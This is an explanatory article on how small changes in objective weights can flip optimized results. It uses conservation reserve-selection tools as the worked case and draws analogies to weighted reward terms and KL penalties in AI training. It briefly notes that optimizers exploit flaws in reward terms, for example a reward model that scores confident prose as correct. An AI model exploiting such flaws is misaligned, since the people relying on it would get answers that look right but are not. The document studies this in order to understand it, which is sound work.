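# How sensitive optimized outcomes are to objective weights: lessons from conservation planning for AI objectives

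## What weighted objectives and reserve selection are

A weighted objective combines several goals into a single number. That number is the sum of an option's scores on each goal, with each score multiplied by a weight that represents how much the goal counts. An optimizer searches for the option with the highest total, or the lowest if the total measures something like expense. Conservation planners use weighted objectives to decide which land or sea to protect. AI developers use them to train models to be accurate, safe, and preferably concise.

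The *objective* is the quantity that the optimizer maximizes or minimizes. Its components are called *terms*, such as species coverage and cost in a reserve plan, or accuracy and safety in an AI system. The number that multiplies a term is its *weight*, and an objective of the form w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … is a *weighted sum*. The *outcome* of an option is its set of separate scores on each term. Two options with very different outcomes can have the same weighted sum. With equal weights, for example, scores of 10 and 0 give the same total as scores of 5 and 5.

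People have to choose the weights, because no survey of a reef can determine how much a hectare of coral should count relative to the income of the people who fish there. The optimizer still requires a number, and sometimes a small change in that number produces a very different plan.

### Choosing sites that complement each other

In reserve selection, the older of the two cases, planners divide a region into *planning units*, parcels that a plan can either select or leave out. These are usually squares or hexagons in a grid, each 1,000 hectares or less, according to *Systematic Conservation Planning*, a textbook chapter from Open Education Alberta. Planners then list the *features* they care about, such as species and habitats, and record which units contain each one. For each feature they may set a *target*, the minimum amount that the plan must contain, such as three occurrences of an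 orchid or 1,200 hectares of a vegetation type.

Suppose there are four sites and four species. Site S1 holds species a and b, S2 holds b and c, S3 holds c and d, and S4 holds a and d. All four sites cost the same, and there is money for two.

The obvious method, ranking the sites by how many species they hold and buying from the top, gives no guidance here because every site holds two. A planner who breaks the tie by going down the list buys S1 and S2, which protects a, b and c but loses d. Of the six possible pairs, only S1 with S3 and S2 with S4 cover all four species, so a planner who picks a pair at random has a one in three chance of covering them all.

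If a surveyor then finds a fifth species, e, at both S1 and S2, those two sites hold three species each and rank above all the others. Choosing the two highest-ranked sites now means choosing the pair that misses d.

The ranking ignores overlap. S1 and S2 share b and e, so buying both protects those species twice and leaves d unprotected. The alternative is to apply *complementarity*, the principle that a site's value depends on what it adds to the rest of the selection. After S1, site S2 adds only c, S4 adds only d, and S3 adds both. The second purchase is therefore S3, which completes the coverage of all five species, and S2 is left out despite tying for first in the ranking. *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, by Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates the principle with a similar drawing, in which a cheaper pair of sites that together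 hold every species is chosen over the two richest sites.

### From Tasmania to a standard procedure

In 1979, the Australian geographer Jamie Kirkpatrick was setting conservation priorities for government-owned land in Tasmania (Justus and Wakil 2021, *The algorithmic turn in conservation biology*). He first scored each area on the number and kinds of species in it. Some areas with several important species scored low, and several high-scoring areas had almost the same species as one another. So he took the top area, treated its species as protected, rescored all the other areas on that assumption, and repeated the step. He published the method in a 1980 report and in *Biological Conservation* in 1983. Policymakers acted on all seven of his recommendations for new conservation areas.

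Over the following decade, three other groups independently found the same principle, one in Britain, one in South Africa and another in Australia. The early versions needed only pencil and paper. In 1988 Chris Margules, A. O. Nicholls and Bob Pressey published the first version that ran on a computer.

A year later Pressey and Nicholls used a similar program to measure how much extra land is needed when reserves are chosen without regard to complementarity. They studied western New South Wales, which has 128 "land systems" (classes of terrain, soil and vegetation) and then had 13 reserves. A plan that started with no reserves needed 7,980 square kilometres to represent every land system once. A plan that started with the 13 existing reserves needed 11,503, or 44% more. Governments had tended to put reserves on land that nobody wanted for farming or mining, and those reserves duplicated one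 another.

By 2000 Margules and Pressey had divided conservation planning into six stages, which Giakoumi and colleagues summarize: gather data on biodiversity, set targets, check how far existing reserves meet them, select additional areas, protect those areas, and maintain the protection. Planners use the optimizer only at the fourth stage, after people have decided what to count and how much of it is enough.

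### The two standard problems

Most reserve selection takes one of two forms. In the *minimum set problem* the planner fixes the targets and asks for the cheapest plan that meets all of them. Let xᵢ be 1 if the plan selects planning unit i and 0 if it does not, let cᵢ be the unit's cost, let rᵢⱼ be the amount of feature j found there, and let Tⱼ be the target for that feature. The problem is then:

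minimize Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ Tⱼ for every feature j.

The *maximum coverage problem* turns this round. The planner fixes a budget B and asks for as many features as the money will buy. With yⱼ equal to 1 if the plan contains feature j and 0 otherwise, and with a weight wⱼ for each feature:

maximize Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B.

In the original four-site case, with a target of one occurrence per species, the solution to the minimum set problem is two sites, and either of two pairs will do. The maximum coverage problem has the same two pairs as solutions when the budget covers two sites. When the budget covers only one site, only two species can be covered, and the weights determine which two.

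The second problem is explicitly a weighted sum. The first has no weights in its pure form, because any plan that misses a target is rejected. But planners usually want more than low cost. For instance, they want reserves to be compact, since scattered small parcels have a long boundary and are hard to manage. Once the objective includes both cost and compactness, someone has to decide how much money it is worth spending to avoid a kilometre of boundary.

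### Marxan, Zonation and prioritizr

Marxan grew out of Ian Ball's doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, and its developers adapted it for the rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef in 2003–2004. It handles a version of the minimum set problem by moving everything into one score, which Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020), in *Marxan User Manual*, write as

cost + BLM × boundary + FPF × penalty.

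The boundary length modifier (BLM) is the weight on compactness. The feature penalty factor (FPF) is the weight on missed targets, and users can set it separately for each feature. Lower scores are better.

The manual works through three candidate plans for three species, with a BLM of 1 and an FPF of 10. The first plan selects three units, has a boundary of 8 and misses no species, so it scores 3 + 8 + 0 = 11. The second selects two units with a boundary of 6 but misses one species, so it scores 2 + 6 + 10 = 18. The third also selects two units with a boundary of 6 but misses no species, so it has the lowest and best score, 8. Targets in Marxan are not absolute, since with an FPF below 3 the second plan would score better than the first despite missing a species.

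A region of only 100 planning units allows 2¹⁰⁰ plans, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so Marxan does not check them all. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse early on and fewer as it proceeds, which helps it escape mediocre plans. Users run it many times and get a set of good plans, which may not include the best one.

Zonation ranks the whole landscape. *Novel methods for spatial prioritization with applications in conservation, land use planning* (Moilanen, Lehtinen and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic procedure. The program starts with every grid cell in place and repeatedly removes the cells whose loss would do the least harm, recalculating as it goes, until none remain. The last cells removed have the highest priority. In the simplest version, the harm from losing cell i is Σⱼ wⱼrᵢⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and rᵢⱼ is now the share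 of that feature's *remaining* distribution that lies in the cell. As a species loses ground elsewhere, its last cells hold a growing share of what is left, so removing them does more harm. This recalculation is how Zonation accounts for complementarity. Zonation needs no targets, which also affects how weights behave.

The third tool, prioritizr, is an R package that can express both standard problems. It passes them to exact solvers, which can prove how close a plan is to the best possible one. The user sets an acceptable gap, as prioritizr's *Package overview* explains, and a gap of zero requires the true optimum. The worked examples there use a gap of 0.1, which allows a plan about a tenth worse than the best. In prioritizr's minimum set problem the targets are hard limits, and the package's help page on RDocumentation notes that Marxan's penalty factors for missed targets are not used.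 Optional penalties, such as the one for fragmented plans, reintroduce weights.

Proof of optimality is useful because step-by-step selection can choose more sites than necessary, even when it accounts for complementarity. Suppose site P holds species a, b and c, site Q holds d, e and f, and site R holds a, b, d and e. The stepwise method selects R first because it has the most species, then has to add both P and Q to cover c and f. It ends up with three sites, although P and Q alone would cover all six species.

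### Irreplaceability

Planners also need to know how much room they have to bargain over a particular site. *Irreplaceability* measures how far a plan depends on a site to meet its targets, given the alternatives. If a species has a target and its only population is at one site, that site is completely irreplaceable, because no plan without it can meet every target. In the original four-site case, no site is completely irreplaceable. If S1 goes to a housing developer, for example, S2 and S4 still cover everything. But without S1, S3 can no longer be half of a complete pair, so planners have to recalculate irreplaceability after every decision.

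There are several ways to measure it. *Chapter 6 Importance*, a prioritizr tutorial, uses a metric that Ferrier and colleagues proposed in 2000, which scores each planning unit for each feature and then gives the unit a total. The metric ignores what the units cost, which a different measure, *replacement cost*, takes into account. Marxan users often use selection frequency instead, the share of runs in which a unit appears. This is convenient, but it partly reflects the weights in the score. A unit can appear in every run because it holds a rare frog, or because it fills a gap that would otherwise lengthen the boundary.

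### How an AI objective is built

AI training selects a *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions. For a language model, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. A *reward* is a number that scores a response. Some rewards come from a simple check, such as whether code passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

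Developers usually want several things from a model, so they score each response on several reward terms and add up the weighted scores. Suppose response A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and response B gets 0.7 for both. With equal weights of 1, A totals 1.3 and B totals 1.4. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the network to make higher-scoring responses like B more likely.

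Left to run, this process can push a language model a long way from the fluent text it produced at the start, towards whatever odd phrasing the reward terms happen to favour. Many training set-ups therefore subtract one more term, the *KL penalty* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). The full objective is to maximize the average of

w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

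where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β is a weight like the others. If the starting policy gave a response a probability of 1% and the new one gives it 50%, the logarithm is log 50, or about 3.9. With β at 0.1, that response has to bring in 0.39 of extra reward to pay for the shift.

The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the response's weighted reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the optimizer act more strongly on the same rewards. In the example of A and B, which start equally likely, B's reward is 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, B ends up 2.7 times as likely as A. With β at 0.01, B ends up about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy almost never produces A.

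### Where the two cases match and where they part

Both kinds of objective add up many terms that don't share a natural unit. Both are also optimized under a constraint. A conservation agency has a limited budget, and a policy has a total probability of 1 to spread over its possible responses, so it can make one more likely only by making others less likely. In both cases, the optimizer is strong enough to exploit flaws in the terms. Serra-Sogas and colleagues warn that species records often cluster around roads and research stations, and that Marxan treats these clusters as the true distribution, which biases reserves towards well-studied areas. A reward model that scores confident prose as if it were correct can cause the same kind of problem.

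Giakoumi and colleagues' survey of planning software includes CAPTAIN, which uses reinforcement learning to choose conservation areas. They add that its abilities on complex planning problems still need assessment. CAPTAIN applies AI to conservation rather than applying conservation's experience to AI. No study appears to have directly tested whether planners' lessons about weights carry over to trained policies, so each lesson is an analogy until an AI experiment supports it.

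A reserve plan is a list of sites, so anyone can put it on a map, see that it leaves out a particular wetland, and ask why. In his editorial for *Reserve Design and Selection* (1999), an issue of the protected-area management journal PARKS, Pressey emphasized that other people can repeat the analysis and that planners can change the data or the goals and see how the map changes. Generating a hundred solutions with Marxan, a reserve-selection program, takes minutes to days on an ordinary computer.

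A policy is harder to inspect than a reserve plan. It consists of a very large number of learned parameters, and developers find out what it does mostly by sampling its behaviour, which doesn't establish what it would do on untried prompts. Each new set of objective weights requires another training run, which for a large model is too expensive to repeat for hundreds of settings. A planner also chooses among existing planning units, whereas a policy can produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

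An exact solver can report that a conservation plan is within 1% of the best possible, so if the plan changes a great deal after the planner enters a new weight, the planner can work out how much of the change the weight explains. Training an AI system provides no such bound. It produces a policy that is good by some measure but an unknown distance from the optimum, and two runs with identical weights can produce different policies. A developer who changes a weight and sees different behaviour must first establish that the weight caused the difference.

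## Why a small change in weights can change the whole result

An exact optimizer working from perfect data can still return a completely different plan after a tiny change in one weight, even when there are only a few options to choose from.

Suppose an agency is comparing three plans for a stretch of coast. It scores each one from 0 to 10 on two terms, habitat protected and income for local fishers. Plan A scores 10 on habitat and 2 on income, which can be written (10, 2). Plan C scores (2, 10), and plan B scores (5.5, 5.5). The agency puts a weight of w on habitat and 1 − w on income, so the totals are:

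- A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- B: 5.5w + 5.5(1 − w) = 5.5
- C: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

| w | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.40 | 5.50 | 7.60 | C |
| 0.49 | 5.92 | 5.50 | 6.08 | C |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 | A and C tie |
| 0.51 | 6.08 | 5.50 | 5.92 | A |
| 0.70 | 7.60 | 5.50 | 4.40 | A |

When w goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the habitat score rises from 2 to 10 and the income score falls from 10 to 2. Few agencies could justify their weights to the second decimal place. Neither score changes when w goes from 0.1 to 0.4, so an agency that tested only those two values might conclude that the weights hardly matter.

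*A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of weights at which an option is best its *critical region*. The point where two neighbouring regions meet is a *breakpoint*. Here C's region runs from 0 to 0.5, A's from 0.5 to 1, and B has no region.

The size of the jump depends on which plans lie between the extremes. If B scored (7, 7), it would beat C whenever w was above 0.375 and beat A whenever w was below 0.625. As w increased, the outcome would move from (2, 10) to (7, 7) and then to (10, 2), so there would be two breakpoints instead of one, but each jump would be smaller. An agency worried about its weights might therefore benefit from looking for a better compromise plan.

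### The best total changes gradually

Let V(w) be the highest total that any plan can achieve at weight w. Plotted against w, each plan's total is a straight line with a slope equal to the plan's first score minus its second. The slope is 8 for A, 0 for B and −8 for C. V(w) equals the highest of these lines at each weight, so its graph is made of straight segments. The graph has no gaps because the highest line changes only where two lines cross.

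V is also convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. At a weight halfway between w′ and w″, the best plan has a total halfway between its own totals at w′ and w″, and those can't exceed V(w′) and V(w″). So V at the midpoint is at most the average of the two. The same argument works for any point in between and for any number of terms. For an optimizer that minimizes its score, as Marxan does, V is concave instead.

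Since no line in the example is steeper than 8, a change of 0.02 in w can change V by at most 0.16. V is 6.08 at both w = 0.49 and w = 0.51, so someone who watched only V at these two weights would not notice that the plan had changed from C to A.

In AI training, a small change in the objective can also change the choice much more than the value. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward function can change the best achievable value only by a proportionate amount, but this limit doesn't apply to the policy. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one strictly better, and a policy that always takes the best action can then switch completely from one to the other. Xu argues that such ties are common in language generation, where many different continuations are equally good.

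In one task in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How (2019) had an agent cross a grid to reach a goal, with a penalty for every step. They computed the optimal values for step penalties from 0 to 0.5, at intervals of 0.1, and used a statistical model to predict the values in between. At a penalty of 0.23, the mean squared error of the predictions was about 0.000015, but the optimal routes at the two ends of the range were quite different. Kusari and How claim that policies interpolate smoothly too, but their proof covers only the change in value, and plans A and C are a counterexample to the wider claim.

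### Finding the breakpoints

A planner can find the breakpoints by hand when there are three plans, but 2¹⁰⁰ plans would mean too many lines to draw. Nemesch and colleagues describe the Eisner–Severance method, which finds the breakpoints using only a solver that can find the best plan for any given weight.

In the original example, the planner solves the problem at w = 0 and gets C, then at w = 1 and gets A. Their lines cross at w = 0.5, so the planner solves it again there. The best total is 6, which A and C already achieve, so no other plan beats the better of the two at any weight, and 0.5 is the only breakpoint. If B scored (7, 7), the third run would find B, with a total of 7. The planner would then solve the problem again where B's line crosses the other two, at 0.375 and 0.625, and find nothing better, taking five runs to find three plans. In general, finding n plans takes between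 2n − 1 and 3n − 2 runs.

For some standard problems, including finding the shortest route through a network, Nemesch and colleagues report that n, the number of optimal solutions, can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They also cover approximate methods, which return a shorter list that always includes a solution within a chosen margin of the best.

If a plan is best at two sets of weights, it is also best at every set on the straight line between them, because a plan that beats a rival at both ends of the line also beats it everywhere between them. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) gives a general proof. A planner who gets the same plan at w = 0.6 and w = 0.8 therefore doesn't need to test 0.7, provided the solver is exact.

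Reinforcement learning tasks have breakpoints too. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Minecart, a simulated mining task in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The three weights are the values of the two ores and the cost of fuel. In the standard version, the possible weights divide into seven regions, each with a different optimal policy. When fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing. In the other six regions, it is to favour the first ore, favour the second, or collect either one quickly, and each of these has a version that accelerates less to save fuel. Crossing into the region where the cart collects nothing changes the outcome far more than crossing into one where it only accelerates differently.

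### Options that no weights select

Plan B is *Pareto-optimal*, since no other plan improves on one of its scores without doing worse on the other. An agency might well prefer it to the two extremes. But the totals for A and C always add up to 12, so the better of them is always at least 6, while B's total is only 5.5. B is therefore an *unsupported option*, meaning that no set of weights in a weighted sum will select it.

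If each plan is a point on a graph with one term on each axis, a weighted sum can find only points on the outer edge of the shape that encloses them all. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that the method can therefore miss Pareto-optimal points when the options are discrete. B lies just inside the line from A to C, which passes through (6, 6). If B were at (7, 7), it would lie outside that line, and some weights would select it.

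Reserve selection is discrete because a plan either includes a planning unit or leaves it out. According to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019), most Pareto-optimal solutions to problems of this type may be unsupported, which means that no weighted sum of the objectives would select them. A planner could therefore try every possible weight and miss most of the reasonable compromises.

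For policies, choosing at random between options can partly solve this problem. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, but no weights give it the highest score. However, choosing at random between the first two sites may yield more of both minerals on average than the third site. Similarly, tossing a coin between A and C gives an average outcome of (6, 6), which beats B.

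Average scores can be misleading when a system mixes different solutions. If the two terms were helpfulness and safety, a language model that gave half its answers in the style of A and half in the style of C would have average scores that looked balanced, even though no single answer was balanced. The survey also points out that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be unethical. A reserve agency can't mix plans at all, because it can build only one.

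*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) gives an example in which the weights miss the option the designer wanted. An agent starts at one of two positions, with equal probability. From the first position, going left leads to a goal at a cost of 10, and going right leads to another goal at a cost of 20. From the second, going left leads to a goal at a cost of 30, and going right leads to a dead end at no cost. The designer wants the agent to reach a goal every time, as cheaply as possible. The agent should therefore go left from both positions, at an average cost of 20.

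To turn this into a weighted sum, So and colleagues assign a reward of 10 for the lowest-cost goal, 20 for each of the other two and 0 for the dead end. The agent then maximizes reward minus w times cost. From the first position, going left is better when 10 − 10w > 20 − 20w, which requires w > 1. From the second, going left is better when 20 − 30w > 0, which requires w < 2/3, so no single weight makes left the better choice from both positions.

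| From first position | From second position | Average reward | Average cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | left | 20 | 25 | w < 2/3 |
| right | right | 10 | 10 | 2/3 < w < 1 |
| left | right | 5 | 5 | w > 1 |
| left | left | 15 | 20 | never |

With w between 2/3 and 1, the agent takes the expensive route from the first position and never reaches a goal from the second.

The result is sensitive to the weight partly because of the rewards chosen. If every goal earned 20, going left from the first position would be better at any positive weight, and any w below 2/3 would give the right answer. The paper by So and colleagues acknowledges that its rewards are just one choice. Designers usually don't know the best policy in advance, though the paper also acknowledges that one who did could choose rewards to produce it.

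They also ran a large search over reward settings with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried five sizes of goal reward, five penalties for not being at the goal and three weights on cost. None of the combinations matched the results of their own method, which treats reaching the goal as a requirement. But PPO isn't an exact optimizer, so some of the gap may come from imperfect training.

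### What raising a weight guarantees

A small change in weights can change the result dramatically. But as long as the optimizer finds an exact optimum each time, raising the weight on one term and leaving the others alone never lowers the score on that term.

The proof takes two inequalities. Let t(x) be option x's score on the term in question, and let r(x) be the weighted total of all its other terms. Suppose x is best when the weight is w, and y is best after the weight rises to w + d. Since x is best at the old weight,

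w·t(x) + r(x) ≥ w·t(y) + r(y).

Since y is best at the new weight,

(w + d)·t(y) + r(y) ≥ (w + d)·t(x) + r(x).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives d·t(y) ≥ d·t(x). Since d is positive, t(y) ≥ t(x).

This holds for any set of options and any number of terms. It also holds for the coastal plans, where raising w lowers the other weight. Dividing both weights by 1 − w leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged and makes the change equivalent to increasing the habitat weight alone.

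The guarantee is limited, because the score may stay the same over a wide range of weights and then jump by 8, as it does between C and A. The other terms can also rise or fall. Suppose one AI system scores 1 for safety, 5 for accuracy and 5 for brevity, and another scores 2, 6 and 3. If accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 1, raising the safety weight from 0.9 to 1.1 switches the choice from the first system to the second, which improves accuracy as well as safety but makes brevity worse.

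The optimizer also has to find the true optimum. If each result can fall short of the best total by up to e, the same two inequalities show only that the score won't drop by more than 2e/d, where d is the weight increase. With a shortfall of 0.05 and a weight increase of 0.01, the score could drop by up to 10. So if a planner raises the weight on wetlands and the new plan contains less wetland, the likely cause is that the search missed the optimum. Marxan's random search can easily produce such a result, and AI training sometimes does too.

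### Different map or different outcome

In the four-site example from reserve selection, S1 and S3 complement each other and together cover all four species, as do S2 and S4. Suppose the planner's software happens to return S1 and S3. The planner then adds a second term for scenery, with a weight of 0.001. S1 and S3 together score 5 on scenery, while S2 and S4 score 6. The totals become 4.005 and 4.006, so the software now returns S2 and S4, replacing both of the original sites.

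Every site on the map has changed, but the plan still covers the same four species. If the planner kept S1 and S3, the loss would be 0.001 out of about 4. This flip is a *swap* between options with nearly the same outcome, whereas the flip from C to A is a *reversal*, in which the outcome changes from one extreme to the other.

The loss in total score at the breakpoint is small in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. At w = 0.51, keeping C instead of switching to A lowers the total score by only 0.16. But if the agency later decides that w should have been 0.7, C's total will be 4.4, compared with 7.6 for A. In the four-site case, the scenery weight would have to be about 3,200 times larger for the choice of pair to make as much difference. A planner who sees the map change should therefore compare the two plans' scores on each term before worrying about the weights.

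A swap can still matter a great deal to S1's owners. The sites may also differ in ways the terms don't cover, for example if one has a rare beetle that nobody has recorded. But planners can use a swap in negotiations, since they can offer either pair.

AI developers sometimes cause swaps on purpose, using what Xu calls the tie-breaker effect. When a reward counts only whether the final answer is correct, a long chain of reasoning and a short one that reach the same answer score the same, so even a small penalty on length can make the short one better. Xu cites Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), who gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.0003 for every token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. A miss of 100 tokens lowered the score by only 0.03. The trained models kept close to the requested lengths and solved more problems than a baseline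 that cut the reasoning off at a limit.

Xu's experiment is harder to interpret. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models, covering safety, human values and general quality, then trained a second copy after slightly modifying the safety reward. The two models scored very differently on a range of safety and values tests. A third model, trained with about 200 ambiguous prompts removed, also differed markedly from the first. These results are consistent with a reversal, but comparing one model with another can't separate the effect of the new reward from ordinary variation between training runs. The experiment also changed a reward model rather than a weight.

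### Flat objectives

Even when a decision varies continuously instead of being a choice between separate plans, a small change in a weight can greatly change the result if the objective is nearly flat around its peak.

Suppose an agency is deciding how many hectares, x, of a ranch to fence off from cattle. Each hectare is worth w, and the rancher would prefer to give up exactly 100. The agency maximizes

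F(x) = w·x − (k/2)(x − 100)²,

where k measures how strongly the objective penalizes departures from 100. The best choice is x = 100 + w/k. With k = 1, raising w from 1 to 1.1 moves the answer from 101 hectares to 101.1. With k = 0.01, the same increase moves it from 200 to 210.

The general formula for a smooth objective with a single peak is

dx/dw = −t′(x) / F″(x),

where t′(x) is the rate at which the weighted term changes with x, and F″(x) is the curvature of the whole objective, which is negative at a peak. With several decisions to make at once, the formula becomes −H⁻¹∇t, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F and ∇t is the vector of rates of change of the term. In both versions the curvature is in the denominator, in effect, so a flatter peak means a stronger response.

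Flatness also limits the loss from keeping the old choice. In the second ranch example, keeping 200 hectares after the weight rises would give a total of 170, compared with 170.5 for the new optimum. Much as in a swap, many different choices are almost equally good, so a small change in the weight can move the optimizer from one to another. If the objective has two separate peaks, however, the formula describes only how each peak moves, and the optimizer can still jump between them, as it does between A and C.

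### How a KL penalty softens a flip

Many AI objectives include a KL penalty with weight β, which adds some curvature. The probability of a response under the ideal policy is then its starting probability times exp(R/β), where R is its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that A and C are now two possible responses to a prompt, with the same scores as before, and that the starting policy is equally likely to give either one. The scaling factor is the same for both, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The odds of A over C are therefore

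exp(R_A/β) / exp(R_C/β) = exp[(R_A − R_C)/β].

The difference in reward is (2 + 8w) − (10 − 8w) = 16w − 8, so the logarithm of the odds is (16w − 8)/β. Leaving B aside, A's share of the responses is:

| w | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 31% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 0.49 | 46% | 17% | almost 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 54% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% | 99.97% | almost 100% |

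With any positive β, A's share changes continuously, so strictly speaking there is no breakpoint. But the contrast is steeper when β is smaller. For A's share to go from 10% to 90%, w has to move by about 0.27 when β is 1, but by only 0.0027 when β is 0.01. A developer who adjusts weights in steps of 0.01 would see the second case as a sudden flip.

Xu proves a general limit of this kind for an entropy bonus, a closely related term that rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The two have the same effect when the starting policy gives every response the same probability. For a single choice, no response's probability can change by more than the largest change in reward divided by 2β. In the example, raising w from 0.50 to 0.51 changes each reward by 0.08, so the limit for β = 1 is 4 percentage points, and the actual change is almost exactly that. For β = 0.01, the limit is 400 percentage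 points, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 100.

This explains how two seemingly conflicting claims about the KL penalty can both be right. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting policy gives every response some probability, the ideal policy does too, and concludes that the ideal policy can't collapse onto a few responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model, and training then tends towards a policy that concentrates on a single output. At w = 0.51 and β = 0.01, the ideal policy still produces C, but only about once in nine million responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as opposing collapse without removing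 its cause, and therefore as needing careful tuning.

The starting policy also affects where the change happens. If it favours C over A by nine to one, w must be higher before the two become equally likely. With β = 1, this even point moves from w = 0.5 to about 0.64. With β = 0.1, it moves only to about 0.51. Two developers who use identical weights but different starting models could therefore end up with one model that favours A and another that favours C.

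The drawback of a large β is that the policy often gives a lower-scoring response. At w = 0.51 and β = 1, it still gives C, which scores lower, 46% of the time. The penalty also doesn't make an unsupported option the most likely response. If B is available and all three responses start out equally likely, B's share at w = 0.5 is 23% with β = 1 and about 0.3% with β = 0.1, so most users would still get one of the two extremes.

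## Deciding which terms the objective contains

Leaving a term out of an objective is the same as giving it a weight of zero. How much more damage this does than a moderately wrong weight depends on the case. In the coastal example it does no more, because an agency gets plan C whether it ignores habitat or gives it a weight of 0.49. Conservation planners have some measurements of the damage from omissions, because they never have maps for every species and have to choose which ones to count.

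### Dropping one species at a time

Kujala, Moilanen and Gordon (2018), in *Spatial characteristics of species distributions as drivers in conservation prioritization*, measured how much a plan depends on each species in it. One of their two datasets held modelled distributions of 504 threatened species in the Greater Hunter region of eastern Australia, at a resolution of one hectare. The other held breeding records of 248 bird species across Finland, in squares of 100 square kilometres.

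From each dataset they drew 12 random sets of 10 species, then enlarged every set to 20, 50 and 100 by adding more species at random, for 96 sets in all. They ran Zonation on each full set, reran it without one of the original ten species, and compared the two rankings of the landscape. Removing each of the ten in turn from all 96 sets gave 960 prioritizations. Statisticians call this drop-one procedure a *jackknife*.

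To compare two rankings, Kujala and colleagues gave every cell a rank between 0 and 1, then divided the average change in rank by 0.5, the average change when a ranking is reversed. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings score 100%, and a random reshuffle would score about 67%.

| Species in the plan | Largest shift from dropping one, Australia | Largest shift from dropping one, Finland |
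|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 7.5% |

A shift of 34% means that a single bird species moved the average cell 17 percentile places, about half as far as a random reshuffle would. These are extreme cases, however, and the least influential species in the ten-species plans shifted the ranking by only about 1%.

The decline down the table is partly arithmetic, since one species is a tenth of a list of ten and a hundredth of a list of 100. But the largest shift fell only 3.6-fold in Australia and 4.5-fold in Finland, so the longer list diluted the most influential species less than the tenfold drop in share would suggest.

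Including a species usually reduced the others' coverage only slightly. In ten-species plans, the average reduction was 0.4% in Australia and 0.5% in Finland. The largest came from including the whimbrel, a wading bird whose Finnish range differs from those of the other nine species in its set. Their coverage fell by 4.5% on average, and in a plan protecting 15% of the country, one of them had 32% less of its distribution protected.

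### Which species move the map

The most influential species were moderately rare and lived where few other species did. A very rare species occupies too few cells to change the ranking much. Almost any plan covers part of a widespread species' range, so adding that species changes little. A species that lives among many others also has little effect, because the others have already raised its habitat's rank. The most influential species occupied about 20% of the region in plans with fewer than 20 species, and less than 10% in plans with more than 50.

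This also explains why the lowest-ranked areas can be unstable. In small plans, dropping a species changed the bottom 1% of the landscape more than the top 1%. Many species share the same rich habitats, which stay near the top whichever species the planner drops. Land can rank at the bottom just because none of the listed species live there, and adding one that does can raise the ranking of a large area. Planners increasingly use the bottom of the ranking to decide where development would do least harm, so a missing species could lead them to approve building on its main habitat. With 50 or 100 species, the top tended to change more, although dropping any one of a few Australian species still changed the bottom much more than the top.

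Kujala and colleagues recommend starting with at least 50 to 100 species. They used a version of Zonation that values each cell by the one species with the most at stake there, and they note that versions adding values across species may be less sensitive. They also didn't vary the weights, so their results show that an omission can matter a great deal, but not that it matters more than a wrong weight.

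### Species lists against species weights

El-Gabbas, Gilbert and Dormann (2020), in *Spatial conservation prioritisation in data-poor countries*, did vary both. They ran Zonation 2,560 times for Egypt, using 178 species of butterflies, reptiles and mammals. The runs covered every combination of:

- four species lists (each group alone, or all three together)
- two statistical models for predicting where species live
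- predictions with and without a correction for sampling bias, the tendency of records to cluster in accessible places
- two rules for removing cells
- four weighting schemes
- ten settings for connectivity, which favours sites close to other good habitat
- plans that had to keep Egypt's existing reserves and plans that could ignore them.

For each run they recorded the average share of a species' distribution that fell within the top 17% of the land. They then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation. The species list mattered most, followed by the bias correction, the strength of connectivity and the choice of model. Keeping the existing reserves also mattered a lot. The species weights had little effect.

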